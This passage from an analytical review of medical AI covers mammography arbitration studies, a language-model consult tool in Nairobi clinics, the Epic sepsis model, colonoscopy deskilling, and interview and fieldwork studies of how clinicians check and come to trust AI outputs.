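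| Study | Flagged only by the system | Recalled | Dismissed | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues, Sweden | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 1,800 | 19 (22%) |
| de Vries and colleagues, Scotland | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 1,290 | 11 (20%) |
| Ng and colleagues, Hungary (routine use) | 1,186 | 48 (4.0%) | 1,138 | 11 (23%) |
| Lehnen and colleagues, Germany | 861 | 149 (17%) | 712 | 10 (7%) |

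Reviewers in Sweden, Scotland and Hungary dismissed about 95% of the cases flagged by machine-learning systems, but found 41 cancers among the rest that ordinary double reading would have missed. In Aberdeen, an earlier arbitration had cleared four of the 11 women whose cancers were found this way. A panel can therefore correct its own programme's mistake when a system's flag prompts another look.

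The German conference recalled a larger share of the women and found cancer in a smaller share of them. How sceptical a panel should be therefore depends partly on the trade-off between missed cancers and needless recalls.

The number of cancers found is also a crude measure of benefit. In the German study, all nine invasive cancers that only the system found were of a type with a relatively good prognosis. The system missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, and four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type. A programme that replaced a reader with the system might find as many cancers as before but miss more of the dangerous ones. But 13 missed cancers are too few to settle this.

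In Aberdeen, reviewers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the flagged mammograms and recalled fewer than 1% of those women. The reason they gave for more than half of their dismissals was that the area had not changed noticeably since an earlier mammogram. They cited benign features for another 30%.

### Dismissed flags with known outcomes

Warren and colleagues could count wrong dismissals because they used old mammograms and knew which women had developed cancer over the following 39 months. They had Google's system replace the second reader for 45,602 women from two London centres. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have referred to them. Their decisions affected no patients, so this was an experiment on cases from routine care.

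The readers dismissed the system's flags for 2,400 women, of whom 2,307 (96%) did not have cancer and 93 did. Accepting every flag would have found at most 93 more cancers and recalled 2,307 more healthy women, about 25 for each additional cancer. By the same reasoning as for the follow-up scan, this would be worthwhile only if delaying a cancer diagnosis were at least 25 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman.

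Even 93 is probably too high. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of these women, and in 36 of those 84 the system had marked only other areas. A recall might have revealed the cancer anyway, but readers who checked the marked areas had good reason to find nothing there. In these cases the system was right by luck, like the Covid model that used the space above patients' shoulders.

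The dismissals nevertheless removed most of the system's advantage. Before arbitration, the system and one reader together flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, while two human readers flagged 15%. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%. The two procedures were almost equally accurate overall, with sensitivities of 49% and 48% and specificities just under 97%. The sensitivities are low because the researchers also counted cancers found up to three years later, many of which nobody could have been expected to see at screening.

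Arbitration therefore made diagnoses much more accurate for healthy women and less accurate for women with early cancers. Because there were far more healthy women, it greatly reduced the total number of errors. The results would still be disappointing for a programme that introduced the system mainly to find cancers earlier.

Earlier mammograms may have contributed to the wrong dismissals. Of the 93 women, 75% had earlier images, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration with the system. A spot that has not changed is less likely to be cancer, but some cancers grow slowly, and readers may have dismissed them for that reason. The system did not use earlier images, and Lange would allow a clinician to use this sort of missing evidence against an output. The images presumably also helped readers dismiss many of the 2,307 false alarms correctly, so hiding them would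 be a mistake.

The readers saw boxes but no scores, whereas radiologists in MASAI saw a risk score for every mammogram and learned the results of their recalls. This may help explain why the MASAI radiologists found more cancers with AI, although the trials differed in many other ways. Warren and colleagues recommend showing a confidence value for each box and telling readers whether the system's outputs were correct.

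Panels also take time. Replacing the second reader reduced the number of readings by 46%, after allowing for mammograms the system could not process, but the share of cases going to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at one centre and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, total reading time still falls by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. The larger increase in arbitration was at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and any hospital adopting that rule should expect more arbitrations.

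### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Mammography involves one type of image and one main question, whereas a general clinic handles almost any complaint. In 2025, Robert Korom and co-authors reported on AI Consult, a language-model tool used at 15 Penda Health primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool checked the clinician's notes and decisions during the visit. It showed green when it found no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians had to read red alerts, but they still made the final decision.

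The researchers compared 39,849 patient visits handled by clinicians with and without the tool, and independent physicians checked a sample of the records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Like PRAIM's safety net, the tool usually responded after the clinician had formed a view.

Unlike the trials with written cases, this study involved real patients and busy clinicians. But the reviewing physicians judged written records, and the tool also prompted clinicians to document visits more fully, which can make the same care look better. The researchers designed it as a quality-improvement study, and it did not show a clear difference in patients' recovery. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, took part in the study.

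### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model, which was available to hundreds of American hospitals, did much worse in an outside test than the company had reported. Epic's figures for the area under the ROC curve were 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In a 2021 observational study of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, Andrew Wong and co-authors found a value of 0.63.

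At the alert threshold studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It would have raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis. A clinician who dismissed these alerts would therefore usually have been right, and a rule requiring a colleague to review each disputed alert would have taken a lot of time to catch a small share of the cases.

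The model added even less to what clinicians already knew. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both identified by the model and not given antibiotics in time. For most of the others, the model either flagged someone clinicians were already treating or raised no alert.

In Ratti and Zuchowski's terms, Epic's figures may have shown that the model worked under the developer's conditions, but not that it would work in Michigan. The reference standard could explain part of the difference, since no single test establishes when sepsis begins, but that would not have made the alerts more useful to the Michigan clinicians.

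### Skill without the system

In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors tested whether clinicians' unaided skill declines after they have worked with an AI system. They used records from 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

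Before the introduction of software that marks polyps, endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, in colonoscopies done without the software, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a decline of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). An endoscopist who gets used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less carefully when there is no box.

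Because the study was observational, other changes could explain some or all of the decline. The patients may have differed in ways that the researchers did not record. The centres also did more colonoscopies in the later period (1,382, including those with AI, compared with 795), so the endoscopists may have been more rushed. Three months seems a short time for someone who has done thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill, but it could be long enough to change a habit of attention. The study did not follow the endoscopists long enough to show whether their performance recovered.

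The evidence that AI helps while it is in use is stronger. *Augmentation or erosion?* names colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit, because researchers have tested both in randomised trials. A hospital could therefore benefit from a system day to day, yet do worse than it did before adopting it when the system fails or clinicians have to judge a disputed output.

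To find out, a hospital would have to keep measuring how well its clinicians perform unaided. This is fairly easy under PRAIM's design for mammograms not tagged as normal, because radiologists gave their own verdict before any alert appeared. A colonoscopy unit would need to switch the system off for some patients, and could justify this more easily if it chose those patients at random and learned from the results.

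## What clinicians say and do when they check an output

Trials and screening programmes count the diagnoses that clinicians reach with a system's help, but seldom record what clinicians do between seeing an output and deciding. To find out, researchers have to watch them work or ask them about it. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina did both for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). Over ten months from January 2019, they observed 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews.

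### Three departments at one hospital

The radiologists specialised in chest, breast or paediatric imaging, and each department had its own diagnostic tool. The chest tool circled possible nodules on CT scans, and the breast tool marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The paediatric tool estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, which helps doctors decide whether to treat delayed growth. All three used neural networks, had performed well in published research and provided no explanations for their outputs.

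In every department, the radiologists made their own diagnosis before they looked at the tool's output, as Kempt and Nagel recommend. The output differed from their diagnosis in most of the cases the researchers observed. On chest scans and mammograms, this was usually because the tool had marked something extra.

Only the chest radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses. When the tool circled a spot they had not noted, they zoomed in, scrolled back and forth through the surrounding tissue, changed the contrast and looked at earlier scans. One radiologist, Dr T, examined three unexpected circles this way, accepted two and rejected the third. Another, Dr F, recognised two circled spots as normal parts of the bones and rejected both.

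Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", although the radiologists were examining the scan, since the tool could not explain its output. The physician who sees a vessel inside the box on a man's chest scan could do the same by checking whether the spot continues as a vessel on the next image, without knowing why the system drew the box. But the method works only for findings that a person can recognise once someone points them out. If a tumour were too faint for any radiologist to see, the same check would lead them to reject a correct output.

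The breast radiologists usually glanced at the marked area and dismissed it. Dr C could not see why the tool had marked some calcifications (tiny flecks of calcium) but not others that looked identical. The paediatric radiologists also kept their own answers. They estimated bone age by comparing each X-ray with a book of standard images, one for each year of age, whereas the tool gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months. Dr D put one boy's bone age between 8 and 9, and the tool put it close to 10. She checked the X-ray against the book again, found nothing new and decided that the tool's estimate was too high.

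### Why only the chest radiologists used the outputs

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. A CT scan can be viewed in many ways, while a hand X-ray is a single image. The chest radiologists believed that their tool found nodules they would miss, but the breast radiologists had concluded over several years that theirs added little. The breast radiologists also had very little time, but the chest radiologists were under pressure too, so lack of time cannot be the whole explanation. Attitudes to AI in general were similar in all three departments.

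The departments differed in disease, type of image and tool, so observation alone cannot separate these causes. Clinicians may also have been right to treat the tools differently. If most of the breast tool's extra marks were harmless calcifications, dismissing them quickly was sensible. In the paediatric department, many disagreements may not have mattered. Published studies had found that the tool's results matched radiologists' conclusions about whether a child's bone age was normal in over 95% of cases, and a difference of a year can leave that conclusion unchanged.

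Lebovitz and colleagues can show that the chest radiologists used the outputs thoughtfully, but not that their final diagnoses were more accurate, because the researchers did not have full information about what happened to the patients. They also describe using outputs without such checks as close to automation. That description fits a clinician who accepts outputs without examining them, but not the breast radiologists, who mostly ignored the tool and so made almost the same diagnoses as they would have without it.

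### The grounds clinicians give for trust

A leader of AI research at the hospital told Lebovitz and colleagues that a tool needs no explanation as long as users can see that it performs well, a view close to reliabilism. The researchers reply that good published results did not persuade the radiologists to rely on the tools. But good results could still justify a belief that clinicians are reluctant to form.

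Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2022), in *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, interviewed 20 people who work with facial analysis, most of them geneticists or data scientists, about what would persuade them to trust it. Facial analysis tools compare a patient's photograph with those of people known to have rare genetic diseases. The interviewees mainly expected trust to come from experience and outside checks. One trusted the stethoscope after using it for nearly 40 years. Another described running a new technology alongside the old one until people are ready to switch. Several wanted molecular tests to confirm the tool's diagnoses, and one wanted a randomised trial, as for a new heart drug.

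Some interviewees wanted to know how the algorithms worked and which patients the developers had trained them on, but one replied that many clinical experts are "black boxes too", because they can hardly explain how they arrive at a list of possible diagnoses.

*Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* (Rai, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 clinicians, 20 developers, 20 adolescents and 20 of their caregivers about tools that infer a patient's mental state from phones and wearable sensors. The table shows what the clinicians said would make an output trustworthy.

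| Ground for trust | Clinicians who raised it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Agreement with other trusted sources, such as colleagues or established diagnostic criteria | 8 |
| Evidence of accuracy, consistency and validation | 7 |
| Agreement with their own beliefs and experience | 6 |
| Clear criteria for classifying patients | 6 |
| Extensive and representative training data | 5 |
| Ability to deal with complex illness | 5 |
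| Use as a support for clinical judgement, not a replacement | 5 |
| A view of the variables behind the output | 1 |

These are counts of clinicians who mentioned a given reason in an open conversation, so the 13 who did not bring up validation may still want it.

Some of these grounds are close to Durán's reliability indicators. Comparing a facial analysis tool's outputs with molecular test results gives an error rate on the clinic's own patients, which is evidence of technical performance. Experience is weaker evidence unless clinicians learn which outputs were right. The breast radiologists had used their tool for years without full feedback on their patients' later health, so they could know how often they disagreed with it but not how often it was wrong.

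A colleague's endorsement can be good evidence if the colleague has tested the tool. If the colleague trusts it because someone else does, a department can rely on a tool that nobody there has examined. One clinician told Rai and colleagues that patients asked no questions about tools from the Department of Veterans Affairs but were reluctant about tools from Google or Amazon. The developer's identity may be evidence of its motives, but it is a poor guide to how often the tool is wrong. Rai and colleagues recommend that hospital review boards vet tools before clinicians use them, much as Schmidt and Blatt want certifiers to do.

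Some requests for explanation are easier to meet than they sound. One clinician wanted to know why a cutoff was 15 and not 20, which developers can answer without tracing how a network reached its output for a particular patient.

Clinicians can also come to accept a tool by helping to build it. Winter and Carusi (2022), in *(De)troubling transparency*, studied a British referral centre for pulmonary hypertension, a rare lung disease, where clinicians worked with developers on a screening algorithm. The clinicians helped to examine the data, build the software and train the model, so they became more familiar with the algorithm and knew much more about how it was built than an ordinary user would. But they also had a stake in its success, and nobody had yet fully validated it, so a physician at another hospital would need results from testing the algorithm as well as the builders' confidence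 in it.

### Agreement as a reason for trust

Rai and colleagues worry most about people who trust an output because it matches what they already think. A data scientist in the facial analysis interviews likewise predicted that clinicians would accept an output that fitted their other evidence, and that the difficulty would begin "when the face disagrees".

Agreement between a clinician and a tool is a reasonable ground for believing a particular diagnosis if the two tend to make different mistakes, but it is a poor measure of how good the tool is. In the earlier example with 100 patients, the system was right in 90 cases and the clinician in 80, and with independent errors they agreed in 74. A tool that copied the clinician's every judgement would agree in all 100 cases but be right in only 80, so a clinician who chose the tool that agreed with them more often would choose the worse one.

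This way of judging tools also encourages false confirmation. A clinician with a wrong diagnosis would see a matching output as a sign that the tool works, and would then have both their own judgement and the tool's agreement as reasons to stop looking. Rai and colleagues suggest that software could ask clinicians to record what else shaped their judgement, or to consider when the output might not apply. They did not test whether such prompts help.

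### Informal review and the time it takes

According to Lebovitz and colleagues, medical professionals ask a colleague for an opinion only occasionally, when they are especially unsure. One physician telephoned Dr E about a possible nodule. Dr E hesitated, asked for time to look more closely, then called back to say that it did look like one. Radiologists who remained unsure also ordered more images. The tools, by contrast, produced an output for every case, including those the radiologist had felt sure about.

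Clinicians can also discuss an opaque output without learning how the tool produced it. Dr D and Dr A once tried to work out what the bone-age tool had used. Dr D said that they might disagree with it if it was using the wrist bones, and Dr A asked whether it was. Neither knew, and Dr A concluded that it was "a mystery". Maps of the image areas that mattered most were available for that algorithm and could have given them a little more to discuss, but the hospital had not installed them. Even without the maps, a colleague could have helped Dr D think through her own reading by asking why she thought the boy's bones looked younger than 10.

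Lack of time limits all of these checks. Each breast radiologist read the images of more than 100 patients a day and spent an average of less than three minutes on each patient. An extra minute on each of 100 patients would add an hour and forty minutes to the day. Dr L said of the tool's output, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

The FDA expects time pressure to increase automation bias, but these hurried radiologists dismissed the machine's suggestions. This may be because they had already made a diagnosis, and keeping it took the least effort. A clinician who sees the output first may find accepting it easiest. A hospital that asks clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the output may therefore also need to give them time to reconsider their diagnosis.

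The chest radiologists spent extra time checking the tool's outputs, and some came to depend on the tool. When it failed one afternoon, Dr V messaged a technician, telephoned when nobody replied and worked on another case while she waited. She then went through the scan several more times and reluctantly reported it without the tool. Lebovitz and colleagues note that vendors tend to promise greater efficiency. Managers who believe them may shorten the time for each scan and so remove the checks that made the tool useful.

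### Interviews and actual practice

Clinicians may describe more careful checking than they carry out. *Redefining intelligence*, a study based on fieldwork in several countries, describes a laboratory in Estonia where an algorithm searched blood samples for patterns linked to rare diseases. The physicians and researchers there said it was important to keep humans involved, but the study reports little evidence of a balanced interaction between physician and algorithm. The algorithm processed so much data that nobody could have repeated its work.

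Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024), in *AI in medical diagnosis*, interviewed 17 dermatologists about using AI to diagnose melanoma. They divide diagnosis into a prediction and a judgement about what to do with it. A doctor working alone makes both, and they are closely connected, but when AI is used, the algorithm supplies the prediction and the doctor adds the judgement. The radiologists in the American hospital, however, made their own prediction before they saw the tool's. A dermatologist who left the prediction entirely to the algorithm would have no diagnosis of their own to compare with it.

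The dermatologists described expectations as well as experience, and they may behave differently when many patients are waiting. Eleven of them worked at a private clinic where the interviewer was the operational director. Göndöcs and Dörfler think her position made honest answers likely, but some employees might hesitate to tell a manager that they skip checks.

The other interview studies have similar limits. Hallowell and colleagues recruited mainly from a consortium that develops or supports facial analysis, and one geneticist who discussed how trust in the software might develop had never used it. In the study by Rai and colleagues, 17 of the 20 clinicians also did research or developed tools. These participants may know more about validation than most clinicians. Their answers help identify possible grounds for trust, but they cannot show how common each ground is in ordinary clinics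 or whether clinicians who cite it make better diagnoses.

### Errors in individual cases

Timothé Ménard and Katrina Bramstedt, writing in the Journal of Hospital Ethics (2026), warn that AI errors become more dangerous when clinicians are complacent. Their two examples are the Epic sepsis model and software that wrongly flagged fresh bleeding on the scans of patients who had recently had brain surgery. A hospital might anticipate such false alarms by asking whether the developers had tested the software on scans taken after surgery. Both examples involve wrong outputs, but neither shows a clinician accepting one out of complacency.

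Kathryn's case is better evidence that people follow wrong outputs, because hospital staff cited her high drug-risk scores before discharging her. A second physician who saw only those scores could easily have made the same mistake, so a useful check had to include the prescriptions the scores were based on.

Lebovitz and colleagues describe a case in which a radiologist may have dismissed a correct output. The radiologist saw a suspicious area on a woman's mammogram that the tool had not marked, and recalled her for more images. A week later, Dr L examined the new images and judged the area benign. A colleague's opinion before the recall might have spared the woman the extra tests. But the researchers did not know whether she later developed cancer, so Dr L's reading does not prove that the tool was right.

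Even if she did not, one case could not show that radiologists should cancel a recall when a tool has marked nothing. Another radiologist in the department, Dr I, said they could not use a missing mark as a reason to skip a biopsy. The results from PRAIM, which used different software, give this caution some support. German radiologists recalled some women whose mammograms the software had tagged as normal, and a few of them had cancer.
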